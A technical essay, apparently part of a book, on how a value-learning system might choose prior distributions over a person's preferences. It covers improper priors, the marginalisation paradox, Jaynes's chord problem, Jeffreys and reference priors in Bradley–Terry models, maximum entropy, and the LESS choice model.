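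If the constant $\beta$ in the Boltzmann model is known, the prior $k(m)/s^2$ gives an improper posterior whatever the person chooses. As $s$ approaches zero, the person's choices become random, and random choice gives any finite record a positive probability. The likelihood therefore cannot cancel the infinite weight that the prior puts near $s = 0$.

### The marginalisation paradox

Improper priors can also make two correct-looking calculations disagree. Stone and Dawid published an example in 1972, and Dawid, Stone and Zidek published a range of similar cases in 1973. *Improper posteriors are not improper* (2017) works through the 1972 example.

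Their example can describe patience. A person waits $x$ minutes for a bus before giving up, and on another day $y$ minutes for a train. Both waits are exponentially distributed, with rate $\theta\phi$ for the bus and $\phi$ for the train, so on average the person waits $\theta$ times as long for the train as for the bus. The distribution of the ratio $z=y/x$ depends only on $\theta$ and has density $\theta/(\theta+z)^2$.

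A learner who hears only the ratio can multiply this density by a prior on $\theta$. A learner who hears both waits starts from the likelihood

$$\theta\phi^2e^{-\phi(\theta x+y)},$$

multiplies by the priors on $\theta$ and $\phi$, and integrates over $\phi$. Suppose $\theta$ is either 1 or 4, with equal prior probability, and the two waits turn out to be equal.

| Information and prior on $\phi$ | Factor multiplying the prior on $\theta$ | Probability that $\theta=4$ |
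|---|---|---|
| Ratio only | $\theta/(\theta+z)^2$ | 0.39 |
| Both waits, flat prior | $\theta/(\theta+z)^3$ | 0.20 |
| Both waits, prior $1/\phi$ | $\theta/(\theta+z)^2$ | 0.39 |

With the flat prior, the probability is 0.20 whether both waits lasted a minute or an hour. Someone who hears only that the waits were equal therefore knows that learning their length will make the probability 0.20, yet the probability given the ratio alone is 0.39. A proper prior on $\phi$ cannot produce this conflict, because under such a prior the probability given the ratio is an average of the probabilities given the actual waits.

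Cutting the flat prior off at a large value $M$ shows where the calculation goes wrong. The truncated prior gives a 90% chance that $\phi$ exceeds $M/10$, so waits are likely to be short enough that the cut-off still affects the answer. The formula with the cube is accurate only for much longer waits, which are very improbable under this prior.

According to *On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions*, Stone and Dawid blamed the paradox on improper priors as such. The paper defends priors derived from symmetry and finds no paradox in the first of Stone and Dawid's two examples when the right symmetry prior is used. The defence works in this example because the rate $\phi$ is measured per minute, so a change of units multiplies it by a constant, and the prior that follows from this symmetry, $1/\phi$, removes the paradox.

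But a prior derived from symmetry can still lead to a contradiction. Suppose the person from the first example goes to the café on exactly those days when their rating would be above zero. If ratings are normally distributed, the share of such days depends only on $\mu/\sigma$. Written in terms of $\mu/\sigma$ and $\sigma$, the prior $1/\sigma$ becomes constant in $\sigma$, because $d\mu=\sigma\,d(\mu/\sigma)$ when $\sigma$ is held fixed. Avoiding the paradox requires a factor of $1/\sigma$ in these coordinates. The other Haar prior, $1/\sigma^2$, has this factor, so it avoids a contradiction about how often the person goes, although $1/\sigma$ is the prior that gives the right frequency for the level lying between two ratings.

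*Statistics with improper posteriors* (2018) treats the paradox as a warning against calculating with improper distributions as if all the rules for proper ones applied. This warning still allows the use of improper distributions, and the third row of the table supports that position. A learner that has to answer many different questions about one person is safer with a proper prior, though this requires stating where the prior ends.

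### Jaynes's solution of the chord problem

In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) used the method to argue that Bertrand's question has one answer. He imagined tossing long straws onto a circle. The question doesn't specify the direction an observer looks from, the circle's size or its position, so he reasoned that if it has a definite answer, that answer can't depend on any of these.

Rotation makes all directions equally likely. For size, let $G(x)$ be the probability that the chord's midpoint lies within a distance $x$ of the centre of a circle of radius 1. A straw that crosses a smaller concentric circle of radius $a$ makes a chord there too, and the distances must follow the same law relative to the smaller radius. Hence

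$$\frac{G(ax)}{G(a)}=G(x),$$

which gives $G(x)=x^q$ for some positive $q$, so the answer to Bertrand's question is $G(1/2)=(1/2)^q$. This rules out Bertrand's first calculation, whose distances follow no such law. His second has $q=1$ and his third $q=2$. Finally, moving the circle shifts each straw's distance from the centre by an amount that depends on the straw's direction. Only a density that is flat in distance survives this, so $q=1$ and the probability is 1/2.

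Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle. The chord lengths of the 128 straws that hit it closely matched the predicted distribution. Jaynes explained the match by arguing that any other distribution would have to change if the circle were moved slightly, and that a person who can barely hit the circle lacks the skill to produce such a change.

Shackel considers the straw problem narrower than Bertrand's because Jaynes's argument needs one straight line to cut many circles, so that the line's chord in one circle determines its chord in the next. Bertrand asked only about chords of a circle, not lines that extend beyond it.

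Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, derives all three of Bertrand's answers from invariance under rotation, scaling and translation. If a dart's landing point is taken as the chord's midpoint, moving the circle does not move that point. Invariance then requires equal probability for equal areas, and the answer is 1/4. If a spinner picks a point on the circumference and a second spin picks the chord's direction, the answer is 1/3.

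One might object that darts and spinners select points or angles, whereas straws select chords. To address this, Drory stood a pointed stick upright on the circumference and let it fall. The stick fell across the circle in 363 of 700 attempts, and 123 of the resulting chords (0.339) were longer than the triangle's side. This proportion agrees with 1/3 and not with 1/2.

The stick has to start on the circumference, so the experimenter must know where the circle is, while a straw can fall anywhere. A defender of Jaynes can point to this real difference between the procedures, but Bertrand doesn't say that whoever picks the chord is ignorant of the circle's position. Jaynes himself accepted that the question could validly be read as ill-posed, and claimed only that his own reading was more useful. Drory agrees that Jaynes's method is useful once someone has specified the procedure, especially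 when it isn't obvious which quantity should be uniformly distributed, but he denies that it can determine which procedure to use.

### Which changes leave a value problem the same

Jaynes's method starts from a set of operations "which we recognize as transforming the problem into an equivalent one". In physics, knowledge of the apparatus often helps us recognize these operations, but for values, recognizing them requires a view about what the learner already knows about people.

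For the discount factor, the method at first seems to settle the earlier dispute. If the value of a reward after a delay $T$ is proportional to $e^{-T/\tau}$, then $g=e^{-1/\tau}$, with $\tau$ in years. Recording delays in months multiplies $\tau$ by 12, so ignorance of the unit leads to a prior proportional to $1/\tau$. For $g$ between 0.5 and 0.99, this prior gives a probability of 0.16 to a horizon above 50 years, close to the 0.18 from a flat prior on $\log H$ and far from the 0.015 from a flat prior on $\log g$.

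But the programmers who record years and months know which unit they use and roughly how long people live. A value of 80 is about a lifetime in years but less than seven years in months. They have no reason to use the same function for both numbers, so the third step of the derivation fails. They can still agree on a prior by converting units, but they then have to base its shape on what they know about people.

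Swapping outcomes requires a similar judgement. In the earlier example of an evening out, the learner may treat the concert and the two showings of the film as three interchangeable outcomes. Each is then the person's favourite with probability 1/3, so the favourite is a showing of the film with probability 2/3. If the learner treats the two showings as one outcome, the film's probability is 1/2. The symmetry argument is valid in both cases, but the learner must first decide whether swapping the concert with one showing of the film leaves the problem unchanged.

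## Priors derived from the likelihood of comparisons

In 1946 Jeffreys proposed a rule for deriving a prior from the likelihood, which a Bayesian learner needs anyway, so the rule requires no judgement about symmetries. It places two candidate value functions farther apart the more differently people who held them would choose.

### Fisher information and the Jeffreys prior

Suppose a parameter $\theta$ labels the candidates and $p(x\mid\theta)$ is the probability of data $x$. The *Fisher information* is

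$$I(\theta)=E\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log p(x\mid\theta)}{\partial\theta}\right)^2\right],$$

where the average runs over the data that $\theta$ would produce. It is large where a small change in $\theta$ makes a noticeable difference to the data. The *Jeffreys prior* is the density proportional to $\sqrt{I(\theta)}$. With several parameters, the Fisher information is a matrix of average products of partial derivatives, and the prior is proportional to the square root of its determinant.

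To see why this rule gives the same probabilities in all smooth coordinates, relabel the candidates by $\phi$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial\log p}{\partial\phi}=\frac{\partial\log p}{\partial\theta}\cdot\frac{d\theta}{d\phi}.$$

Squaring and averaging gives $I(\phi)=I(\theta)\,(d\theta/d\phi)^2$, and therefore

$$\sqrt{I(\phi)}=\sqrt{I(\theta)}\,\left|\frac{d\theta}{d\phi}\right|.$$

Every density changes by this same factor when coordinates change. Applying the rule to $\phi$ therefore gives the same probabilities as applying it to $\theta$ and then converting.

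Mana and Palmisano (2015), in *Covariant priors and model uncertainty*, describe the Jeffreys prior as the limit of a grid of equally probable candidates, spaced so that each step to a neighbour brings the same gain in information. For the discount factor, this spacing is the same whether the candidates are labelled by $g$ or by $H$.

*Reference priors*, which the statistician José-Miguel Bernardo introduced in 1979, start from how much an experiment can be expected to teach. A reference prior maximises the expected gain in information in the limit where someone repeats the experiment endlessly. In regular models where every parameter is of interest, this is usually the Jeffreys prior. When only some parameters are of interest, the analyst treats the rest separately, and the result depends on which ones matter. Mana and Palmisano show this for a normal distribution, the model used earlier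 for café ratings. The reference prior for the level $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$ is $1/\sigma$, whereas Jeffreys's rule applied to both at once gives $1/\sigma^2$. For the ratio $\lambda=\mu/\sigma$, which determined how often the person went to the café, the reference prior in the coordinates $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2+\lambda^2}}.$$

The first prior is constant in these coordinates, so the two priors give different distributions over the same person's value function. The new prior avoids the marginalisation paradox, but an analyst who uses reference priors has to start from different beliefs depending on the question.

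### Two options

Let $d$ be the difference in reward between tea and coffee for some person, and $q=1/(1+e^{-d})$ the chance that they choose tea, as in the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta=1$. If they choose tea, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $d$ is $1-q$. If they choose coffee, it is $-q$. The Fisher information is therefore

$$I(d)=q(1-q)^2+(1-q)q^2=q(1-q).$$

The Jeffreys prior is proportional to $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ in the coordinate $d$. Since $dq/dd=q(1-q)$, it is proportional to $1/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ in the coordinate $q$. Ramachandran and Amir suggested this U-shaped curve for the rewards of states in planning problems. Here it is a prior over the probability of choosing tea, and the corresponding density over reward differences has a single peak at zero.

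*Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (Whelan, 2017) compares this prior with one that is flat in $q$ and one that is flat in $d$ and therefore improper. In terms of $q$, the improper prior is $1/(q(1-q))$, the formula Jaynes derived for an unknown probability of success.

| Prior | Density in $q$ | Density in $d$ | Chance that one drink wins both of two comparisons | Chance that the person picks one drink at least 95% of the time |
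|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in $q$ | constant | $q(1-q)$ | 2/3 | 0.10 |
| Jeffreys | $1/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ | $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ | 3/4 | 0.29 |
| Flat in $d$ | $1/(q(1-q))$ | constant | 1 in the limit | 1 in the limit |

We can reach the limits in the last row by cutting off the flat prior at a maximum difference and then raising that maximum. With $d$ between −10 and 10, the chance that the same drink wins both comparisons is 0.90.

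The fourth column also gives the probability that the person will repeat their first choice. After $x$ choices of tea in $n$ comparisons, the probability of choosing tea next time is $(x+a)/(n+2a)$, where $a$ is 1 for the prior flat in $q$, 1/2 for the Jeffreys prior and 0 for the prior flat in $d$. Each prior thus has the same effect as adding $a$ imaginary choices of each drink. After seven choices of tea in ten, the three predictions are 0.67, 0.68 and 0.70. After a single choice of tea they are 0.67, 0.75 and 1, so the choice of prior matters more when a learner has little evidence about each pair of options.

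The Jeffreys prior also helps with point estimates. After one choice of tea, the maximum-likelihood estimate of $d$ is infinite, but the posterior density of $d$ under the Jeffreys prior peaks at a reward difference of 1.1, where $q=0.75$. David Firth showed in 1993 that in models of this type, the Jeffreys prior removes the leading term of the peak's bias in large samples. *Priors for Reducing Asymptotic Bias of the Posterior Mean* (2024) finds that removing this term for the posterior mean requires the square of the Jeffreys prior.

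The square of the Jeffreys prior depends on the parametrisation. Squaring it in $d$ gives $q(1-q)$, which is the prior flat in $q$, and squaring it in $q$ gives $1/(q(1-q))$, which is the prior flat in $d$. A learner therefore needs the prior flat in $q$ for unbiased estimates of reward differences and the prior flat in $d$ for unbiased estimates of choice probabilities. Under the prior flat in $d$, for example, the posterior mean of $q$ equals the observed share of choices whenever the person has chosen each drink at least once.

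### The questions a learner plans to ask

Jeffreys's rule ends the dispute between the programmer who stores the discount factor $g$ and the one who stores the horizon $H$. To apply it, they must say what data they expect. Suppose they will ask whether the person prefers one unit a year for ever, worth $H$, to $X$ units at once, and that $\beta=0.1$. The chance of choosing the yearly payments is then 0.5 if $H=X$ and 0.73 if $H=X+10$. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to

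$$\frac{1}{\cosh\big(0.05\,(H-X)\big)},$$

which peaks at $H=X$, where the answer is hardest to predict and therefore most informative. With $H$ between 1 and 100, the probability of a horizon above 50 depends on the planned question:

| Offer of units at once, $X$ | Probability that $H>50$ before the person answers |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 0.88 |

The two programmers now get the same prior whichever parameter they store, but a colleague who plans to offer a different sum will get a different prior. This dependence on the planned question is less arbitrary than dependence on coordinates, because the question is a fact about the world rather than a label. It is still hard to justify as part of a belief about the person, whose patience doesn't depend on what someone is about to ask.

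The Jeffreys prior also depends on when the learner plans to stop. Suppose a person chooses tea, tea and then coffee. If the learner had planned exactly three comparisons, the probability that the next choice is coffee is $1.5/4=0.375$. If it had planned to stop at the first coffee, it would have expected more comparisons from people who rarely choose coffee. It would then have expected more information about such people, so the prior gives them more weight, and the probability falls to $1/3.5=0.286$. Many Bayesians hold that conclusions should depend on the data only through the likelihood, which is the same function of $q$ in both cases.

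*Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021) points out that repeating the same experiment leaves the Jeffreys prior unchanged. A hundred repetitions multiply the Fisher information by a hundred everywhere, and the resulting constant factor cancels when the prior is normalised. A laboratory that always runs one kind of measurement can therefore keep one prior. But a learner that chooses each question based on earlier answers does not know its questions in advance, so it has no obvious Fisher information from which to compute a prior.

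### Adding a third option

With three drinks, only the reward differences affect choices, and two of them determine the third. Write $q_{ij}$ for the chance that drink $i$ wins against drink $j$, $n_{ij}$ for the number of planned comparisons between them, and $m_{ij}=q_{ij}(1-q_{ij})$. The square root of the determinant gives the density

$$\sqrt{n_{12}n_{13}\,m_{12}m_{13}+n_{12}n_{23}\,m_{12}m_{23}+n_{13}n_{23}\,m_{13}m_{23}}$$

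over two of the reward differences. Whelan sets all the $n_{ij}$ equal, since otherwise the prior would treat the options differently before any data arrived. The $n_{ij}$ then drop out, leaving

$$\sqrt{m_{12}m_{13}+m_{12}m_{23}+m_{13}m_{23}}.$$

He next supposes that two options are compared twice and the third is never compared. With a Jeffreys prior for two options, the probability that each wins once, in a given order, is 0.125, and the probability that one of them wins both comparisons is 0.75. With the prior for three options, these probabilities are 0.108 and 0.784. Listing a third option therefore makes the learner expect a stronger preference between the first two.

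The same effect is clearer when the plan does not compare all pairs equally often. Suppose the learner will compare tea with coffee and coffee with juice, but never tea with juice. Then $n_{13}=0$ and the density reduces to $\sqrt{m_{12}m_{23}}$, so the two planned differences are independent and each has the two-option Jeffreys prior. The difference between tea and juice is the sum of these two, so it is usually larger in magnitude than either.

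| Planned comparisons | Tea and coffee split, in a given order | Coffee and juice | Tea and juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair equally often | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| Only tea–coffee and coffee–juice | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.091 |

The figure of 0.091 is $\tfrac14-\tfrac1{2\pi}$, rounded to three decimal places. Before the person has chosen anything, the learner's prior assigns them a stronger expected preference between tea and juice than between the other pairs, only because every planned comparison includes coffee.

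### Whelan's four requirements

Whelan wanted a prior for rating sports teams from their results, and listed four properties that it should have. The Bradley–Terry model is the same for teams as for drinks. A team's *strength* is the exponential of its reward, so its log-strength is the reward itself. In terms of options, the requirements are:

1. Swapping two options leaves the prior unchanged.
2. Swapping winning and losing leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't matter whether the person names the option they like more or the one they like less.
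3. The prior is proper.
4. Removing an option from the list leaves the prior for the remaining options unchanged.

| Prior | Swap options | Swap winning and losing | Proper | Remove an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in log-strength | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Maximum entropy, relative to flat preference probabilities | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Jeffreys, equal numbers of comparisons | yes | yes | yes | no |
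| Dirichlet, equal parameters | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Independent Gaussians in log-strength | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Independent generalised logistics in log-strength | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The maximum-entropy prior in the table has a density over reward differences proportional to the product of all the $m_{ij}$. For two options, this prior is flat in $q$, and the chance of a split in a given order is 1/6. Whelan finds that adding a third option raises this chance under the maximum-entropy prior but lowers it under the Jeffreys prior. An irrelevant option can therefore make a learner expect stronger or weaker preferences, depending on the rule used to derive its prior.

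A *Dirichlet* distribution is a distribution over shares that sum to 1, here each option's share of the total strength. When all its parameters equal 1, it is flat over the shares, like the flat prior over weights that leads to rank order centroid weights. Under this prior, there is a 58% chance that the middle one of three drinks is closer in reward to the best drink than to the worst. Rewording the question can change the learner's beliefs about the person's tastes. If the learner instead asks which drink the person would rather do without, and puts the same flat prior on shares of dislike, there is a 58% chance that the middle drink is closer to the worst.

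Independent priors on the rewards meet the fourth requirement automatically, since removing one option doesn't affect the others. They also need to be identical, symmetric around some value, and proper. Whelan puts forward two families that satisfy this. One gives each log-strength a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. The other, the *generalised logistic*, has a density proportional to

$$\left(\frac{e^{\lambda}}{(1+e^{\lambda})^2}\right)^{\eta}$$

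in the log-strength $\lambda$. It has the same effect as $\eta$ imaginary wins and $\eta$ imaginary losses for each option against an opponent of strength 1. With $\eta=1$, the chance of beating that opponent is uniformly distributed.

The four requirements don't determine the width of the prior within each family. Phelan and Whelan (2017), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Bradley-Terry for Applications in Major League Baseball*, base the width on earlier seasons. They choose the Gaussian family, estimate $\sigma$ at between 0.235 and 0.316 for the seasons from 2010 to 2016, and use each season's estimate to build a prior over $\sigma$ for the next. The setting $\eta=1$, which might seem a neutral default, has a variance of 3.3, equivalent to a $\sigma$ of 1.8. It implies a 65% chance that one of two teams would win more than three-quarters of their games against each other, compared with 0.3% under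 a Gaussian with the 2016 estimate of 0.262.

The width of the prior matters in the same way when the options are texts or drinks, because it describes how far rewards spread relative to the person's consistency. In baseball, this spread can be estimated from past seasons. A learner could similarly estimate it from other people's choices and require, as Phelan and Whelan do for teams, that the prior favour no particular option. This prior would no longer be derived from the likelihood alone, but a researcher could check its basis.

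Whelan's requirements also come from a setting where fairness matters. A rating system should not favour a team for its name, but a learner with reason to think people prefer food to poison should use that information. The fourth requirement carries over best, because nobody can list in advance every option a person might face. Independent rewards are one simple way to meet it, but they ignore the relations between rewards that helped Ramachandran and Amir in their adventure games. A Gaussian process can express such relations and still meet the fourth requirement, since removing a point leaves the distribution over the others unchanged.

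### Rewards that the data cannot identify

If the learner never plans to compare juice with anything, then $n_{13}=n_{23}=0$ and the three-option formula is zero everywhere, so it cannot be normalised and Jeffreys's rule gives no prior. Whelan avoids this by computing the prior as if the learner would compare every pair equally often.

The same failure occurs whenever some change to the parameters leaves all choice probabilities the same. The Fisher information in that direction is zero, so the determinant is zero too. Examples of such changes are adding a constant, rescaling when an unknown $\beta$ can offset it and, for demonstrations, potential shaping. Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2017), in *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*, exclude these cases by assuming that the data can in principle determine every parameter.

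The usual repair is to work only with the identified quantities, as Whelan does with reward differences. Jeffreys's rule then weights a set of equivalence classes by how well the planned data can distinguish the classes in it. The number of ways to write each class down doesn't affect the weight, as it would under a flat prior. But the rule doesn't determine how to divide the weight within a class. A learner that has seen only demonstrations and later needs to distinguish between the two seaside candidates must get that part of its prior from another source.

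The Jeffreys prior fails for large models for a simpler reason. Each distinct pair of options in the comparison plan provides information along one direction in parameter space. If a reward model has more parameters than there are distinct pairs, the plan provides no information along some directions, and the determinant of the Fisher information matrix is zero for every setting of the parameters. A model with a billion weights and a million planned comparisons therefore has no Jeffreys prior over its weights.

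### Many parameters

A parameter can also be identified in principle and yet have almost no effect on the data. The Jeffreys prior exists in that case, but may behave badly. The square root of the Fisher information measures the distance between candidates in standard deviations, so a direction of length 50 contains about 50 distinguishable candidates, while a direction much shorter than 1 contains candidates that the data can't separate. Both kinds of direction affect the prior, because it weights regions by volume, which depends on length in every direction.

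Mattingly and colleagues illustrate this with a cone. One parameter, $\vartheta$, runs from 0 at the tip to 1 at the base and has a length of 50. The other $n$ parameters describe the position within a cross-section whose width shrinks to zero at the tip and is too small to observe anywhere. The Jeffreys prior for $\vartheta$ alone is then

$$(n+1)\,\vartheta^n.$$

With no other parameters, the top tenth of the first parameter's range has a probability of 0.10. Adding 25 others raises this to 0.94, although no planned observation will provide information about those 25. For example, the first parameter could be how much a traveller cares about speed, and the others could be weak preferences that can vary slightly more in people who care about speed. The learner would begin almost certain that the traveller cares a great deal about speed.

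Abbott and Machta (2022), in *Far from Asymptopia*, calculate the effect on estimates. In a similar cone of length 50 with 25 faint dimensions, a reading of 10 with a standard error of 1 gives a posterior mean of about 12. The effect is much worse in a more realistic model, where they infer decay rates from 26 readings of a sum of exponentials, taken at times between 1 and 5 with a noise level of 0.1. They keep the readings and the noise fixed and vary the number of rates from 1 to 26. The same formula would describe how a group of people with different discount rates collectively values a reward $t$ years away.

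With three rates, the Jeffreys prior fits the data reasonably well. With 26, the centre of the posterior is more than 20 standard deviations from the best fit, and the experiment would be expected to provide less than one bit of information about the parameters. One bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Abbott and Machta also measure a prior's *worst-case bias*, which is how strongly it disfavours the predictions of the parameter values it treats worst. For the Jeffreys prior with 26 rates, this bias is more than 500 bits. In two models of enzyme reactions, it is about 14 bits with three parameters and 28 bits with eight.

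More data would eventually solve the problem, but the amount needed is impractical. Repeating an experiment $M$ times multiplies every length by $\sqrt M$. Abbott and Machta note that scientific models commonly have directions $10^{-10}$ times as important as the main one, so detecting them would take $10^{20}$ repetitions. The Jeffreys prior is the right limit for that much data, but it does not change when an experimenter has only ten readings.

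Both papers recommend choosing the prior that maximises the expected information from the amount of data that will actually be available, rather than from infinitely many repetitions of the experiment. This prior still does not depend on the choice of parametrisation, and it ignores parameter directions along which the model's predictions vary too little for the data to detect. In the decay model, it performs equally well with 3 rates and with 26. It is nearly always discrete, with all its weight on a finite number of points.

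This discreteness is awkward for value learning. Mattingly and colleagues show that for a single toss of a coin of unknown bias, the best prior puts half its weight on a coin that always lands heads and half on one that always lands tails. A learner that plans a single comparison between tea and coffee would therefore assume that the person always chooses the same drink. If it then made a second comparison and got the other answer, it would have observed something it had given probability zero, and Bayes' theorem would give no posterior. For two planned comparisons, the best prior puts 15/34 of its weight on each of the two extremes and 2/17 on complete indifference. The chance that the same drink wins both comparisons is then 16/17, or about 0.94, compared with 0.75 under the Jeffreys prior. Maximising the information the learner expects to gain favours people whose answers are predictable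 once their type is known, but it provides no evidence that real people are like this.

Abbott and Machta accept that approximations may be more useful than the exact optimum. They tried independent Gaussian priors on the logarithms of the decay rates, without trying to fit the geometry of the model. This did better than the Jeffreys prior in high dimensions, though it too got worse as parameters were added. They suggest adjusting the settings of such families of priors to lower the worst-case bias. This would also be a way to choose the width that Whelan's requirements leave open.

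The Jeffreys prior can work well even in models with many parameters. Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz (2023), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression*, study estimates that maximise the likelihood times the Jeffreys prior. Their results are directly relevant to the Bradley–Terry model, which is a form of logistic regression. Earlier work had found that these estimates have little bias even when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of observations, as long as it stays smaller. Their large computer experiment supports a simple rescaling that makes the estimates even more accurate, including in cases where maximum likelihood gives no finite answer.

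Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz examine the peak of the posterior, while Abbott and Machta examine its mean. Their models also differ. In the decay model, a few combinations of parameters determine nearly all of the output, but this need not be true of a regression with well-chosen inputs. A learner that gives each of fifty drinks its own reward and compares them evenly is probably closer to the regression. One that computes rewards from many overlapping features is closer to the decay model. Abbott and Machta name neural networks among the systems where nobody yet knows which details one can safely ignore.

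### Drawing samples from the Jeffreys prior

Even where the Jeffreys prior exists, it is hard to compute with, because the total weight needed to scale the density is rarely known. *A Metropolis-Adjusted Langevin Algorithm for Sampling Jeffreys Prior* (Shi, Lakshminarayanan and Rojas, 2025) gives an algorithm that draws samples without this total. It moves a parameter value a small step towards higher Fisher information, adds random noise, and then accepts or rejects the move with a probability that corrects for the step size. This probability depends only on ratios of densities, so the unknown total cancels. When no formula for the Fisher information exists, the algorithm estimates it by simulation.

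They tested it on a bent coin and a model of financial volatility, each with one unknown parameter, and on a Weibull distribution, which has two and which engineers use to model the lifetimes of components. In the Weibull test, they used samples from the Jeffreys prior to train an estimator rather than to represent beliefs. For small values of the shape parameter, this estimator was clearly more accurate than one trained on uniformly drawn examples, even though the test cases were also drawn uniformly. The Jeffreys prior had concentrated the training examples in that region, where the data are most informative about the parameter. Scaling the method up to reward models would require computing or estimating a determinant at every step, and the computing time for an exact determinant grows roughly with the cube of the number of parameters.

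## Priors derived from entropy and description length

Unlike the Jeffreys prior, the principle of maximum entropy and the universal prior do not depend on the questions a learner plans to ask. Maximum entropy spreads probability as evenly as the known facts allow, while the universal prior gives more probability to candidates with shorter descriptions.

### Entropy needs a reference measure

The *entropy* of a distribution over a finite list is $-\sum p_i\log p_i$. It is zero when one possibility is certain and highest when all are equally probable. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known facts. When no facts are known, it reduces to the principle of indifference.

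For a continuous family, one might replace the sum by $-\int p\log p$. But a change of coordinates multiplies the density inside the logarithm by a Jacobian factor, so the result changes too. Maximising it in the discount factor $g$ gives a prior flat in $g$, and maximising it in the horizon $H$ gives one flat in $H$. The remedy is to define entropy as

$$S=-\int p(\theta)\,\log\frac{p(\theta)}{\mu(\theta)}\,d\theta,$$

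where the *reference measure* $\mu$ is a second density that converts in the same way as $p$. The Jacobian factors then cancel. If $\mu$ integrates to 1, $S$ is never positive and equals zero only when $p=\mu$. With no facts to respect, the maximum-entropy prior is therefore $\mu$ itself. Whelan obtained his maximum-entropy prior for paired comparisons from a $\mu$ that was flat in the preference probabilities. Had he made $\mu$ flat in the reward differences, the method would have returned the improper prior instead.

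Adding a fact does not remove the dependence. Suppose a survey has found that people's horizons average 10 years. The maximum-entropy prior is now proportional to $\mu\,e^{\lambda H}$, with $\lambda$ chosen to give that average. For horizons between 1 and 100:

| Reference measure flat in | Probability that $H>50$, no facts | The same, with a mean horizon of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $g$ | 0.01 | 0.066 |
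| $\log H$ | 0.15 | 0.026 |
| $H$ | 0.51 | 0.004 |

The survey reverses the order of the answers. Matching it removes nearly all the weight on long horizons from the measure flat in $H$, which has a mean of 50.5, and adds some to the measure flat in $g$, which has a mean of only 4.7. The largest answer is still about fifteen times the smallest.

Jaynes accepted in 1968 that entropy cannot determine the reference measure $\mu$, and he used transformation groups to find it. Ramachandran and Amir's appeal to maximum entropy also requires a reference measure, one under which the rewards of different states are independent.

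### Duplicate options in the choice model

The likelihood can contain a reference measure as well. Among all random ways of choosing that earn a given average reward, the Boltzmann model has the highest entropy. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, adopts the model for this reason. On a finite menu, the reference measure counts every option once. When the options form a continuum, such as the paths a robot arm could take, the density of a path $\xi$ is

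$$p(\xi)=\frac{\mu(\xi)\,e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{\int \mu(\bar\xi)\,e^{\beta R(\bar\xi)}\,d\bar\xi},$$

and programmers usually make $\mu$ constant in whatever coordinates they use for paths.

Suppose a person walks at between 2 and 6 km/h and doesn't care how fast. If the reference measure $\mu$ is flat in speed, the probability that they walk faster than 4 km/h is 0.50. If it is flat in minutes per kilometre, which run from 10 to 30, the probability is 0.25. If the person actually walks faster than 4 km/h half the time, their behaviour is consistent with indifference under the first measure. Under the second, with $\beta=1$, the reward for fast walking must be $\ln 3\approx1.1$ higher than for slow walking. Since $\mu e^{\beta R}=e^{\beta R+\log\mu}$, choices alone cannot separate the reference measure from the reward, and a learner with the wrong measure will attribute the error to the person's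 preferences.

Duplicating an option has the same effect on a finite menu. Listing an option $k$ times is equivalent to raising its reward by $(\ln k)/\beta$. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) describes two equally good paths around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. The Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 0.50. Adding two more paths on the right, nearly identical to the existing one, lowers the probability of going left to 0.25.

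Their alternative divides each path's weight by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

$$p(\xi)\propto\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\int s(\xi,\bar\xi)\,d\bar\xi}.$$

The similarity $s$ is highest for paths with identical features, such as the same distance from an obstacle, and decreases as a Gaussian function of the difference between their features. Three identical paths therefore have the same total weight as one. LESS stands for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections".

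In an online study, Bobu and colleagues asked people to choose between a good path on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% went left. Another group saw the same left path and three similar ones on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of this group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. In fact 41% did, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. However, the test treated the first group's 47.5% as exact. Allowing for sampling error in both groups, which had 40 and 37 members, gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the difference from the Boltzmann model. The result favours LESS, but it is based on little data and one very simple choice.

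They also simulated demonstrators who followed one model or the other, and inferred their rewards with both. Each model gave better inferences when the demonstrator followed it, much as each formula for surrogate weights did best under its own prior. The simulations also show that, if people follow LESS, the Boltzmann model learns too little from a demonstration that resembles many other possible paths and too much from one that resembles few.

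In a further test, twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. Nobody knew their true rewards, so Bobu and colleagues measured only how much the inferred rewards varied with the random sample of alternative paths used in the calculation. In the task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, rewards inferred from one person's demonstration varied less under LESS than under the Boltzmann model when the sample had at most 100 paths. With 300 or 1,000 paths, there was no significant difference. When the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations, the inferred rewards varied less under the Boltzmann model.

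LESS requires a choice of coordinates for features instead of paths. Its correction weights paths so that their density is approximately uniform over the feature values that occur. For the walker, the reference measure is roughly flat in speed or in minutes per kilometre, depending on which is used as the feature. This is still an improvement where researchers can find out which options people regard as similar. Bobu and colleagues list the reliance on features chosen in advance as a limitation.

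The Boltzmann model remains standard in later work. Under Pitis's axiom about relative odds, adding two paths on the right cannot change the odds of the left path against the original right one, so the left path must lose probability. Anyone who thinks it should not lose probability when the added paths are near-copies of the original right one has to reject the axiom as a description of people.

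### Weighting candidates by their shortest program

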